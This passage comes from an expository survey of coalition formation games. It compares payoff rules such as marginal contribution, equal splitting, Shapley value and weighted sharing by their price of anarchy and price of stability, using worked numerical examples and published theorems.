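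Piliouras and colleagues argue that worst cases like this can give too pessimistic a picture. They study congestion games, in which an agent's payoff from using a resource depends on how many agents use it. In these games, the equilibria that attain the standard worst-case bound are unstable, and agents who gradually adjust their behaviour almost never settle in them. That argument doesn't apply to the three jobs, because each worker would strictly lose by moving alone, and equilibria with this property attract agents whose behaviour is already close to them.

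The loss is smaller when agents are less redundant. Konda and colleagues measure redundancy with a number C, which is 0 if an extra agent always adds as much as the first and 1 if its contribution can fall to nothing. In their model, if agents take turns choosing once each and all try to maximize the grand total, the optimal total is at most 1 + C times the total they reach. Agents who try to maximize their own marginal contributions make the same choices.

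A different payoff rule would free the two workers. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study problems of this kind, in which a job's value counts once however many agents do it. They consider rules that pay each agent a fraction of its job's value, where the fraction depends only on how many agents share the job. The marginal-contribution rule pays an agent the full value if it is alone on a job and nothing if it shares one. The rule with the best price of anarchy also pays agents who share a job. If up to ten agents can share a job, it pays each of two agents 41.8% of the job's value and each of three agents 25.4%.

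With these payments, worker 2 leaves job C for a 41.8 share of job A. Worker 1's pay on A also falls to 41.8, so it moves to B for 99, and the workers reach the optimum. But the same payments can make an optimum unstable. If there are only two jobs, worth 100 and 40, and each worker can do either, the optimum is one worker on each, for a total of 140. The worker on the 40 job can get 41.8 by joining the other worker, so both end up on the 100 job and the total falls to 100.

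Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for rules of this form, provided the fraction never rises as more agents share a job.

| Rule | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 1 |
| Best worst case, with no limit on how many agents share a job | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Only the marginal-contribution rule has a price of stability of 1, and any rule with a price of anarchy below 2 has a price of stability above 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid this trade-off by giving agents extra information. Agents switch between the two rules depending on whether other agents, connected to them through a chain of possible swaps, could reach a more valuable unclaimed job. This design achieves a price of anarchy of 1.58 and a price of stability of 1, but the game is not hedonic because an agent's payoff depends on more than its own team and job.

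### The four workers, and the cost of complements

The bound of 2 does not cover the four workers. A worker alone produces nothing but adds 500 or 800 by joining the right partner, so values are not submodular. The marginal-contribution rule leaves two partitions Nash stable:

| Partition | Total value | Pay of workers 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 1,000 | 500, 500, 500, 500 | 2,000 |
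| {2,3}, {1}, {4} | 800 | 0, 800, 800, 0 | 1,600 |

In the first partition, worker 2 would contribute −3 − 500 = −503 if it joined the pair {3,4}. In the second partition, worker 2 would give up 800 to earn 500 with worker 1. Workers 1 and 4 cannot help anyone by moving.

Equal splitting has the same two stable partitions here, but the marginal-contribution rule pays out twice as much. Workers 2 and 3 each get 800 for a project worth 800 in total, because the project would be worth nothing if either of them left. When a project needs all of its k members, the rule pays out k times the project's value.

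When values are not submodular, the loss can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose three workers can produce 900 together, but fewer than three produce nothing. If all three start alone, none gains by joining another, so they stay alone and produce nothing. Bachrach and colleagues describe the same problem in projects that yield nothing until enough people put in effort. The new rule also doesn't improve the outcome in the game with two pairs that dislike each other. Each agent's marginal contribution in that game is exactly twice its original payoff, so the group of all four is still stable.

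Paying out more than a coalition produces is a problem only when the payoffs are money. The designer can recover the excess by charging each agent a fixed fee. Because the fee does not depend on the agent's coalition, it does not change which coalitions the agent prefers. A fee of 250 per worker would reduce total pay in the optimal partition to 1,000, which is what the pairs produce. But the designer would have to know the optimal total to set this fee. In the other stable partition, workers 1 and 4 would earn nothing and still owe 250 each, so they would rather not take part.

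The overspending can keep a team together when a balanced budget cannot. Bachrach and colleagues describe a project that needs all of its members, one of whom has a private project on the side. Suppose four workers can produce 400 together. Any rule that divides exactly 400 based only on the shared project gives at least one worker no more than 100. That worker might be the one who could make 101 alone, and would then leave, reducing the total from 400 to 101. The marginal-contribution rule keeps all four workers by paying each of them 400, at a total cost of 1,600.

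### Groups that move together and members who refuse

An agent's gain is guaranteed to equal the change in total value only when one agent moves at a time. If workers 2 and 3 can leave their partners to form a new pair, each raises its pay from 500 to 800, even though total value falls. Each is paid the full 800 that they create together, so that value is counted twice. The optimum is therefore not core stable.

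The loss can be greater with larger teams. Suppose nine agents form three teams of three. Each team is worth 100 and needs all its members, so every agent gets 100. One member of each team could leave to form a new team worth 101, which also needs all three of its members. Each of them would gain 1, but the three original teams would become worthless and the total would fall from 300 to 101. Every core stable partition contains the new team, so even the best of them achieves just over a third of the optimum.

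A theorem by Bachrach and colleagues does not rule this out, because its condition on marginal contributions fails here. The theorem guarantees half the optimum in any outcome that is stable against group moves, as long as no agent lowers the total by taking part and each gets at least its marginal contribution. Bachrach and colleagues measure both the total and the contribution by the sum of the agents' payoffs. If one of the nine agents drops out of its team, that sum falls by 300, but the agent was getting only 100. The condition is much easier to satisfy when values are submodular, because a company can then pay every worker at least its marginal contribution without exceeding its budget.

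Submodular values cause a different problem if members can turn newcomers away because, as Augustine and colleagues note, a worker's pay under this rule can fall as the company grows. Suppose there are ten workers and two companies. One company produces nothing. At the other, the first worker adds 100, the second 99, the third 98 and so on. One worker is already at the productive company. If workers can move freely, the other nine join and the total reaches 955. If the first worker can veto newcomers, they refuse even the second, who would add 99 to the total but cut the first worker's pay from 100 to 99. The total then stays at 100, less than a ninth of the optimum. The bound of 2 is therefore more reliable for robots that can join any team than for employees who have a say in hiring.

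## Dividing a coalition's whole value by a fixed rule

The marginal-contribution rule can distribute more than a coalition produces, or less when values are submodular. Partners who jointly own a project have no one else to cover a shortfall or take a surplus, so they need a budget-balanced rule. People who share a network link also need one, because their payments have to cover its cost. In *On Proportional Allocation in Hedonic Games*, Hoefer and Jiamjitrak treat credit for joint work, such as a scientific paper, as another fixed amount to divide.

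### What budget balance costs

A designer who insists on budget balance can no longer guarantee that the optimum is stable. Suppose task A is worth 2 whether one agent or two agents do it. If both do it, at least one of them, say agent 1, gets 1 or more. Suppose also that only agent 1 can do task B, which is worth 0.99. The optimum has agent 1 doing B and agent 2 doing A, for a total of 2.99. But agent 1 would leave B to get at least 1 from A, so no stable assignment produces more than 2. Giving agent 1 less than half of A doesn't help, because agent 2 then gets more than half and might be the one who can do B. Marden and Wierman (2009), in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, proved in general that no budget-balanced payoffs can guarantee that the optimum is Nash stable.

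Budget balance within each coalition also rules out transfers between coalitions. Airiau and Sen, in *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure*, give an example with five agents. In the optimal partition, agent 1 works alone and produces 4, agents 2 and 3 produce 8, and agents 4 and 5 produce 10. Agent 1 could produce 10.5 with any one of the others. They suggest that agents 4 and 5 pay agent 1 something for working alone. This makes leaving less tempting, but no division of the total of 22 gives every pair at least what it could produce. They also cite a theorem by Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze about agents who negotiate their shares freely. It implies that if transfers within coalitions cannot protect an optimal partition from group departures, transfers between coalitions cannot either.

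The table gives worst cases for three budget-balanced rules, where n is the number of agents and k is the size of the largest productive coalition. In the submodular cases, as in Fair Value games, workers choose among companies and never lower a company's value by joining.

| Rule | Stability notion | Values | Stable partition always exists | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
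| Equal splitting | Core | Any | Yes | k | k |
| Equal splitting | Nash | Any | No | Unbounded | Undefined in some games |
| Order of arrival | Nash | Submodular | Yes | At most 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | Nash | Submodular | Yes | 2 − 1/n | 2 − 1/n |

### Equal splitting

Equal splitting gives every member of a coalition the same amount:

u_i(S) = v(S) / |S|.

Any two agents therefore agree that, of two coalitions containing them both, the one with the higher value per member is better. This agreement guarantees a core stable partition. The coalition with the highest value per member forms first. None of its members can get more anywhere else, so none of them will join a deviating group. The remaining agents then repeat the step until nobody is left. Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer used this argument in a 1988 study of partnerships. Hoefer and Jiamjitrak show that forming coalitions in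 this order leads from any starting partition to a core stable one in at most n steps.

The procedure takes no account of what the chosen members could have produced with the agents they leave behind. With the four workers, it forms the pair 2-3 first and strands the other two. Hoefer and Jiamjitrak show that the prices of anarchy and stability are both exactly k in the worst case. The upper bound assumes that nobody loses anything by being alone, and its proof is short:

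1. Take a core stable partition and any coalition C from the optimal partition. The members of C cannot all gain by forming it, so at least one of them already gets v(C)/|C| or more, which is at least v(C)/k.
2. Pick one such member from each optimal coalition. Optimal coalitions don't overlap, so these are all different agents, and together they get at least 1/k of the optimal total.
3. Nobody's payoff is negative, and all payoffs add up to the stable total. The stable total is therefore at least 1/k of the optimum.

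The example of nine agents in three teams of three shows that the loss can be this large. Under equal splitting, each member of the new team gets 33.67 instead of 33.33, so the team still forms and the total falls from 300 to 101. With k teams of k members, the same construction reduces the total by a factor of nearly k. Every core stable partition includes the new team because it has the highest value per member, so all of these partitions have the same low total.

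If agents move one at a time, equal splitting may leave no stable partition, as with the producer of 10 and its follower. When a Nash stable partition exists, its total value can be arbitrarily far below the optimum. The three workers who are productive only as a trio stay alone under this rule too.

### Crowding onto one task

Equal splitting guarantees a Nash stable partition when a coalition's value depends only on how many members it has, but that partition can lose nearly half of the optimal value. Suppose n agents choose among n tasks. Task A is worth n however many agents do it, and each of the other n − 1 tasks is worth slightly less than 1. Assigning one agent to each task gives the optimal total, nearly 2n − 1. But if all n agents choose A, the total is only n, and the partition is stable because each agent receives 1 and would receive less by moving to another task.

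With ten agents, task A worth 10 and each other task worth 0.99, the optimal total is 18.91. An agent on one of the small tasks gets at most 0.99, but would get at least 1 by joining A, even if all nine others were there. All ten agents therefore end up on A, where they get 1 each, and the total is only 10. No other assignment is Nash stable, so the price of stability is 1.89. Letting agents move in groups makes no difference, because anyone who leaves A gets less than 1.

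The tenth agent on A adds nothing to A's value, so its payoff of 1 comes entirely from the other nine, whose payoffs fall from 1.11 to 1 each. The marginal-contribution rule would pay a second agent on A nothing, so nine of the agents would do the small tasks.

### Paying by order of arrival

Crowding stops if newcomers cannot take a share of what earlier arrivals produce. Augustine and colleagues study this rule in what they call Labor Union games, after industries in which long-serving employees earn more than new ones with the same skills. Each worker gets what they add to the members who joined before them:

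u_i = v(P_i with i) − v(P_i),

where P_i is the set of current members who joined before i. These amounts always add up to the company's value. If values are submodular, a worker's pay never falls while they stay. Later arrivals don't affect it, and the departure of an earlier colleague can only raise it.

In the crowding example, the first agent to choose task A gets 10. An agent who joined it would get nothing, so the other nine each do a small task for 0.99, and the agents reach the optimum.

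Augustine and colleagues prove that n workers who start without a company reach a Nash stable assignment after one move each. Each worker picks the company that pays them most, and later arrivals only make the other companies less attractive. The optimal assignment is also stable against deviations by groups, because a group's departure never lowers the pay of anyone outside it. If some members gained and none lost, total pay would exceed the optimum. The price of anarchy is at most 2, by the same proof as for Fair Value games, because a newcomer gets the same pay under both rules.

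If the worker with the most to gain always moves next, workers also quickly reach at least about half of the optimum from any starting assignment. With 100 workers, 231 moves are enough to reach 49.5% of it.

The game is no longer strictly hedonic, since a worker's pay depends on the past as well as on who is in the company now. This extra information gets around the impossibility result. *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) shows more generally that making payoffs depend on a "state" can overcome the impossibility result.

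The outcome can then depend on who chooses first. In the previous section's example with two workers and three jobs, if worker 2 chooses first, it takes A, worker 1 takes B, and the total is 199. If worker 1 chooses first, it takes A and keeps it, leaving worker 2 with C and a total of 101.

Without submodular values, these guarantees fail. In a productive pair of the four workers, the first member gets 0 and the second gets everything. The 800 partition is then unstable, because whichever of workers 2 and 3 was there first can earn 500 by joining its other partner. The optimum is the only Nash stable partition, but the workers may never reach it. Starting with all four alone, they can move as follows:

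| Move | Mover's pay before | Mover's pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 2 joins worker 3 | 0 | 800 |
| Worker 3 leaves and joins worker 4 | 0 | 500 |
| Worker 3 leaves and joins worker 2 | 500 | 800 |
| Worker 2 leaves and joins worker 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Worker 2 leaves and joins worker 3 | 500 | 800 |

Worker 2 is now with worker 3 again, as after the first move, so the cycle can repeat until worker 1 or 4 moves at the right moment.

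### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes the effect of history by averaging a member's order-of-arrival pay over all possible joining orders:

u_i(S) = Σ [|T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T of other members of S, including the empty set. The factor before the marginal contribution is the probability that exactly the members of T arrive before i.

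In the earlier example, the producer of 10 and its follower produce 8 together. The producer adds 10 if it arrives first and 8 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. The follower adds 0 if it arrives first and −2 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is −1. The follower does better alone, where it gets 0, so it doesn't start the endless chase that occurs under equal splitting.

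The Shapley value guarantees a Nash stable partition for any value function. Every such function is a sum of bonuses and penalties, each of which counts only when a particular set of agents is together. In the example, agent 1 carries a bonus of 10 and the pair carries a penalty of 2. The Shapley value divides each bonus or penalty equally among the agents in its set, whereas the marginal-contribution rule gives each of them the full amount. Dividing each bonus and penalty that currently counts by the number of agents in its set, and adding the results, gives an exact potential, because this sum changes by exactly an agent's own gain or loss when that agent moves.

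The agents crowd onto the same task because this potential differs from total value. If task A is worth 2 however many agents do it, two agents on A contribute 2 each, minus a penalty of 2 for the pair. Total value includes the full penalty, but the potential includes half of it. When both agents do A, the potential is therefore 3 and the total value is 2. If one of them does a task worth 0.99 instead, both the potential and the total value are 2.99. The agents' moves raise the potential, so they both end up on A. The Shapley value and equal splitting coincide here because the agents are interchangeable.

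Augustine and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 − 1/n for submodular values. The crowding example comes arbitrarily close to this bound, even for the best stable assignment, as the small tasks' value approaches 1. Augustine and colleagues also construct a game with only two companies whose price of stability is 2 − 4/(n + 1), which is 1.64 for ten workers.

Their 2011 proof wrongly assumes that a stable assignment with everyone at one company must be optimal. The crowding example disproves this, but the bound still holds in that case. Let T be the workers who would remain at the company in the optimum, and V the company's current value. The other workers get at least what they would produce elsewhere in the optimum. Each member of T has a 1 in n chance of arriving first, so together they get at least v(T)/n. The optimal total is therefore at most v(T) + V − v(T)/n, which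 is at most (2 − 1/n)V.

When coalition values are not submodular, the Shapley value has no such bound. The payoffs in the game with two pairs that dislike each other are already Shapley values, so all four agents can still form a stable coalition worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. For the four workers, the Shapley value splits each productive pair's value equally, so the partition worth 1,000 and the one worth 800 are both Nash stable.

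The Shapley value does not guarantee a core stable partition either. When a coalition's value is a sum over its pairs, the rule gives each member half the value of every pair it belongs to, so any two agents value each other equally. The game by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez is of this kind, and it has a potential but no core stable partition. Equal splitting thus guarantees stability against deviations by groups but not against moves by single agents, while the Shapley value guarantees stability only against single moves.

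The Shapley value can also be slow to compute. In a coalition of 20, one member's payoff depends on 524,288 marginal contributions, whereas the marginal-contribution rule needs one. Some value functions allow a shortcut. Augustine and colleagues describe a setting in which a company's value is the total worth of the skills present among its workers, and exactly two workers have each skill. If both work for the same company, the Shapley value gives each of them half of the skill's worth, while dividing by order of arrival gives all of it to the first to join.

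### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

A designer who wants to favour some agents can use a variant of the Shapley value. A weighted Shapley value divides each bonus or penalty in proportion to fixed weights. If two workers with weights 3 and 1 produce 500 together and nothing alone, they get 375 and 125. A generalised weighted Shapley value also ranks agents in priority classes, and each bonus is shared only by the highest-ranked agents in the group that generates it. If the first worker ranked above the second, the first would get the full 500.

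Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, prove that a budget-balanced rule guarantees a Nash equilibrium in every game in their model if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value. Agents in the model choose among resources, possibly several at once, and each resource's value depends on who uses it. The designer knows the possible value functions but not how many resources there will be or which agents can use them. Earlier work had shown this result only for one worst-case value function, which left open whether a designer who knew the actual function could use other rules.

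Even without budget balance, designers can guarantee equilibria only if the payoffs are generalised weighted Shapley values, but of the total amount paid out instead of the value produced. The marginal-contribution rule is one such rule. In the example of the producer and the follower, it pays them 8 and −2, a total of 6. These are the Shapley values of a game in which the pair's penalty is −4 instead of −2. All rules of this form give the game a potential or a slight variation of one, so designers cannot guarantee equilibria without one or the other.

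The theorem is less restrictive for hedonic games, where each agent belongs to only one coalition. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that other budget-balanced rules can work in some settings when agents may choose only one resource. Generalised weighted Shapley values still guarantee a Nash stable partition in hedonic games, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are the only rules that do.

It also doesn't guarantee efficiency. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a result by Marden and Wierman that, for a particular submodular value function and any positive weights the designer chooses, there is a game in which even the best equilibrium achieves only half of the optimum.

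### Which rules guarantee core stability

Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, answers the corresponding question for groups that can leave together. He considers rules that set each member's share from the coalition's output alone. This excludes the Shapley value, which also depends on what smaller groups could produce. Each share must rise continuously and without limit as output grows.

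Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two agents rank the coalitions that contain both of them in the same order, with a possible exception for the coalition of everyone. Pycia proves that a rule guarantees a core stable partition for every possible set of outputs if and only if it always produces pairwise-aligned preferences. If two agents disagree about two coalitions, some choice of outputs for other coalitions creates a cycle in which every candidate partition loses members to another. No such cycle can form if agents agree whatever the outputs are.

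The theorem requires a sufficiently varied set of possible coalitions. It covers games in which any group can form, and job markets in which each of two or more firms can hire at least two workers but not all of them. It doesn't cover games limited to pairs. In those games, any two agents share only one possible coalition, so they cannot disagree about how to rank the coalitions they share. Even so, the three agents who each prefer a different partner have no core stable partition.

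Equal splitting and Nash bargaining both produce aligned preferences. Nash bargaining divides output to maximize the product of the members' utilities. Pycia shows that every budget-balanced rule that produces aligned preferences also maximizes such a product, with some suitable function in place of each agent's utility, in all coalitions except possibly the coalition of everyone. He finds that preferences can conflict under Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining, which in his example divides output in proportion to the utility each member would get from all of it.

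His example has two firms, F and G, and two workers, a and b. Firm F produces 27 with worker a and 25 with worker b, and firm G produces 1 with either. In scenario 1, F produces 39 with both workers and G produces 36. In scenario 2, F produces 27 with both and G produces 43, and G can also produce 1 alone. The core stable partitions have these total values:

| Rule | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
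| Optimal total | 39 | 43 |
| Equal splitting | 28 | 43 |
| Nash bargaining | 28 | 28 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining | 39 | No stable partition |

In scenario 1, the two rules that guarantee stability do worse than the one that doesn't. Under equal splitting, firm F and worker a each get 13.5 as a pair but would get 13 if worker b joined. They therefore leave b out, although b would add 12 to F's output and adds only 1 at G. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining, F hires both workers because it gets 14.2 with both and 13.1 with only a. Worker a would rather be the only one hired, a kind of disagreement that alignment rules out.

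In scenario 2, no partition is stable under Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining. If firm G hires both workers, worker a can increase its share from 13.0 to 13.9 by moving to firm F. Firm F then prefers worker b, with whom it gets 13.9 instead of 13.1. But worker b prefers to rejoin worker a at firm G, where b gets 11.4 instead of 11.1.

A designer usually cannot avoid such losses by steering agents towards a better stable partition. Pycia shows that when preferences are strict and aligned, including over the coalition of everyone, there is only one core stable partition, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability.

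Nash bargaining loses the most in scenario 2, because worker a gets 6.7 at firm F and less at firm G, even though G's team would produce 43. Pycia describes this as a form of hold-up, in which agents with strong bargaining power cannot commit to paying a weaker one enough to join them. Firm G could raise worker a's pay above 6.7 and still gain, but the fixed rule does not allow it.

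## Setting shares and influence weights to make the optimum stable

A designer not bound to a fixed rule can set each project's shares separately, and so give a worker more for staying in a productive team. Hoefer and Wagner ask how far such a designer must depart from equal shares to make an efficient partition core stable.

### Shares for every possible project

In their model, the designer knows which groups could carry out a joint project and what each project is worth. For every project, including those that will never go ahead, the designer decides what fraction of the value each member would get. The fractions add up to 1, so the rule is budget balanced. The model treats working alone as worth nothing, so if someone could earn 10 alone, the designer subtracts 10 from the value of every project that includes that person and divides what remains.

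If shares were unrestricted, the designer could make an optimum stable by giving one member of every rival project nothing, since that person would never leave an optimal project for it. But people would then get no credit for work they had done. Hoefer and Wagner therefore require that every member of every project get at least a fraction α of its value. If the largest project has k members, α can be at most 1/k. A higher α makes shares more equal.

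If the four workers could negotiate freely, worker 1 would have to offer worker 2 more than the 400 available from an equal split with worker 3, and would keep less than 20% of their 500. A designer can leave worker 1 almost twice as much by also reducing worker 2's share of the pair 2-3. Hoefer and Wagner choose these shares:

| Pair | Value | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 500 | 192 for worker 1, 308 for worker 2 |
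| 2-3 | 800 | 307 for worker 2, 493 for worker 3 |
| 3-4 | 500 | 250 for each |

Worker 3 would gain 243 by pairing with worker 2, but worker 2 would lose 1, so the optimum is core stable. No other partition is core stable. If workers 2 and 3 are together, worker 1 gets nothing, and workers 1 and 2 both gain by forming a pair. Worker 2 can make that move alone, so the optimum is also the only Nash stable partition.

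The smallest share in the table is just over 38%, which is close to the highest minimum possible. To keep the pair 2-3 from forming, either worker 2 or worker 3 has to prefer their current coalition. If every share is at least α, that worker gets at most 1 − α of the 500 in the current coalition and would get at least α of the 800 in the pair 2-3, so 500(1 − α) has to be at least 800α. This gives α ≤ 5/13, or about 38.5%.

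### Choosing which projects to protect

For larger games, Hoefer and Wagner give an algorithm that takes an optimal partition, the minimum share α, and a list of possible projects with their values. It builds a stable partition one project at a time.

1. Find the most valuable project still on the list, and call it S.
2. Choose a project to protect. If S belongs to the optimal partition, protect S. Otherwise, look for an optimal project that overlaps S and is worth more than kα times as much as S, and protect that one. If there is none, protect S.
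3. Split the value of the protected project equally.
4. In every other project on the list that shares a member with the protected one, give one of the shared members only α. Divide the rest among the other members.
5. Take all these projects off the list and start again, until the list is empty.

The protected project stays together because each rival needs one of the protected project's members who would not gain by joining the rival. That member gets at least 1/k of the protected project's value but only a fraction α of the rival's value, and no rival on the list is worth more than S.

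Step 4 of the published algorithm contains a slip. It gives each of the other members of a rival project S′ a share of (1 − α)/|S′|, but there are only |S′| − 1 of them, so the shares add up to less than 1. In a pair with α = 25%, one member would get 25% and the other 37.5%, leaving 37.5% unassigned. The correct share is (1 − α)/(|S′| − 1), which is never below α because α is at most 1/k. The proof still works because it relies only on the share of the member who stays.

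In the four-worker example, the most valuable project is the pair 2-3, worth 800, but it isn't part of the optimal partition. The pair 1-2 overlaps it and is worth 500. With α = 25%, this exceeds the threshold of kα × 800 = 400, so the algorithm protects 1-2 and gives each member 250. In the pair 2-3, worker 2 would get 200 and worker 3 would get 600. The only productive pair left is then 3-4, whose members also get 250 each. Worker 2 gets more in 1-2 than in 2-3, so the optimum is stable.

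If α is 31.25% or more, the algorithm protects the pair 2-3 and the total falls to 800, although shares of 38% can still make the optimum stable. The algorithm does not find these shares because it always splits protected projects equally, whereas the hand-picked shares give worker 2 more than half of the pair 1-2.

### How much equality costs

The algorithm loses value only when it protects a project outside the optimal partition. Such a project has at most k members, so it displaces at most k optimal projects. Each of these is worth at most kα times as much as the protected one, or the algorithm would have protected it instead. The optimal total is therefore at most k²α times the stable total, and the price of stability is at most

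max{1, k²α}.

At α = 1/k, this equals the bound of k for equal splitting. When α ≤ 1/k², some optimal partition is always stable.

Hoefer and Wagner also prove that no way of setting the shares can do much better. For every k above 2, they construct a game in which the price of stability is at least (k² − k)α. With k = 3 and α = 25%, for example, the game has two teams of three worth 300 each. An outsider can form a new team worth 401 with any one member of each. No matter how the designer divides each 300, someone in each team gets 100 or less. Each member of the new team must get at least a quarter of 401, or 100.25. The member with the smallest share in each old team will therefore join the outsider, and the total falls from 600 to 401.

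For projects of up to k members, the two bounds leave only a narrow gap:

| Largest project | Equal share | Minimum share that always allows a stable optimum | Minimum share above which some games lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 33.3% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 5 members | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 members | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |

In large teams, then, a designer who wants to guarantee efficiency must be willing to give some members of some projects almost nothing.

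The problem is easier when coalitions are pairs, for which the general bound already allows a minimum share of 25%. Hoefer and Wagner raise this to one third in two-sided markets, such as those that match workers with employers. In these markets, any rival pair is worth at most as much as the two optimal pairs it would break up together, since the optimum would otherwise include it. At least one of those optimal pairs is therefore worth at least half as much as the rival. A person who gets two thirds of that pair's value, and would get only one third of the rival's, has no reason to leave.

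An optimal pair can give two thirds to only one of its members, but both may have tempting alternatives. Hoefer and Wagner follow chains that alternate between optimal and rival pairs. They show that if the demands along a chain conflicted, switching partners along it would raise the total, which is impossible at an optimum. Two-sided markets have no chains that circle back in a way that would break this argument.

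A designer can promise a minimum share of at most one third. If the pair 2-3 were worth 999 instead of 800, the optimum would be stable only with a minimum share of 33.4% or less.

When anyone can pair with anyone, some games require more unequal shares. Suppose the pair 1-2 is worth 71, the pair 3-4 is worth 100, and worker 2 could produce 170 with either worker 3 or worker 4. The optimum keeps the pairs 1-2 and 3-4, for a total of 171. If the minimum share is above 29.5%, worker 2 prefers to leave worker 1, so the optimum is stable only if workers 3 and 4 would both turn worker 2 down. But one of them gets at most 50 in their current pair, which is only 29.4% of 170, so that worker would accept. For pairs in general, the highest minimum share that can always make the optimum stable is therefore between 25% and about 29%.

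### Ruling out the poor stable partitions

So far, the guarantee covers only the best stable partition. Hoefer and Wagner extend it to every stable partition if the game is inclusion monotone, meaning that a project is worth more per member than any smaller project that some of its members could carry out by themselves. Games with only pairs always meet this condition.

The extended algorithm gives α to every shared member of a rival project instead of just one, and the members from outside the protected project divide the rest. Projects that lie entirely inside the protected one split their value equally, and inclusion monotonicity makes them less attractive. All members of the protected project then prefer it to any rival still on the list, so they would leave any partition without it to form it together. Only one partition is core stable, so the price of anarchy is also at most max{1,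 k²α}.

Hoefer and Wagner argue that a designer cannot do without the condition, but their proof has a gap. In a game very close to their example, four workers produce 400 together, any three produce 301, and smaller groups produce nothing. According to their argument, the group of four can break up a trio only by offering its members more than they produce by themselves. It cannot afford this for every trio, so some trio must be stable. This overlooks that one trio can break up another. Suppose the group of four pays 100 each, and the trios divide their 301 like this:

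| Trio | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50 | 100 | 151 | – |
| 1, 2, 4 | 100 | 151 | – | 50 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 151 | – | 50 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 4 | – | 50 | 100 | 151 |

No trio leaves the group of four, because one member of the trio would drop from 100 to 50. In every trio, two members gain by replacing the third with the worker left out. The group of four is therefore the only core stable partition, and the price of anarchy is 1.

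The designer gains little from this, however. Workers who start in a trio cycle through the four trios forever and never reach the group of four, because the one who gets 151 would refuse to join it.

### One influence weight for each person

Hoefer and Jiamjitrak criticise the earlier model for giving the designer "an unnatural amount of freedom" to set shares project by project. In their own model, each person has a single influence weight, such as a scientist's reputation or a contributor's standing on an online platform. Every project divides its value in proportion to its members' weights:

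u_i(S) = v(S) × r_i / (sum of r_j over all members j of S).

*Friendship, Altruism, and Reward Sharing in Stable Matching and Contribution Games* (2012) had studied this rule for pairs under the name "Matthew Effect sharing". The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who already have a reputation to get more of the credit.

Any set of weights guarantees a core stable partition. A person's weight is the same in every project, so each person prefers the project with the highest value per unit of total weight. Preferences are therefore pairwise aligned, as Pycia's theorem requires. Groups leaving for better projects must eventually stop, so workers cannot cycle as the trios did. Equal splitting is the case in which all weights are equal.

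Weights that aren't designed for efficiency, however, can make a stable partition very inefficient. Suppose a junior researcher with weight 1 and a famous one with weight 999 could produce 1,000 together, of which the junior would get 1. Two juniors could produce only 3 together, but each would get 1.50. The juniors therefore pair up, the famous researcher works alone and produces nothing, and the total is 3 instead of 1,000. More extreme numbers can make the loss arbitrarily large.

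Hoefer and Jiamjitrak adapt the earlier algorithm to choose weights that lead to a good partition. The designer picks a factor x by which weights rise from one round to the next.

1. Give each remaining project a score of v(S)/(|S| − 1 + x). This is what an ordinary member would get if one colleague had x times everyone else's weight.
2. Take the project with the highest score. Protect it, unless it is outside the optimal partition and overlaps an optimal project whose value per member exceeds that score. In that case, protect the optimal project.
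3. Give all members of the protected project the same weight, which is 1 in the first round, x in the second, x² in the third and so on.
4. Remove every project that includes any of these people, and repeat.

A member who left a protected project to join people protected later would have to share with someone at least x times as influential, and would get less than before.

For the four workers, x = 2.5 is enough. The pair 2-3 has the highest score, 800/3.5, or about 229. The pair 1-2 overlaps it and is worth 250 per member, so workers 1 and 2 get weight 1, and workers 3 and 4 get weight 2.5. Worker 2 gets 250 with worker 1 but would get only about 229 with worker 3, who would get the other 571. Workers 1 and 2 therefore form a pair whatever the others do, which leaves workers 3 and 4 to pair with each other, so only the optimum is core stable.

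### How unequal the weights have to be

Hoefer and Jiamjitrak measure inequality by the largest weight divided by the smallest. They also call this ratio α, but here a higher α means *less* equality. Each round protects at least k_min people, where k_min is the size of the smallest project, so there are at most n/k_min rounds. To keep the ratio within α, the designer sets x = α^(k_min/n). For inclusion-monotone games, the price of anarchy is then at most

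max{1, k²/(k − 1 + x)}.

With equal weights, x is 1 and the bound is k. It falls to 1 when x reaches k² − k + 1, which is 3 for pairs. Because x is multiplied again in every round, the ratio this requires grows exponentially with the number of people. For 20 people who work in pairs, the bound depends on the ratio as follows:

| Largest weight ÷ smallest | x | Bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
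| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 59,049 | 3 | 1 |

It is not known whether such extreme ratios are necessary. Hoefer and Jiamjitrak prove only that some games need a ratio of at least n − 1, which is 19 for 20 people. In their example, any two of ten central people can form a pair worth 100. Each central person also has their own partner, and together they are worth slightly more than 50. The optimum pairs each central person with their own partner. If all those partners have weight 1, the weights of any two central people must differ by at least about 2, or the two would leave their partners to work together. The central people therefore need weights of about 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19.

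Some games require exponential ratios if the designer also wants everyone to get an equal share of the project they end up in. For pairs, the required ratio is then 3^(n/2 − 1), or 19,683 for 20 people.

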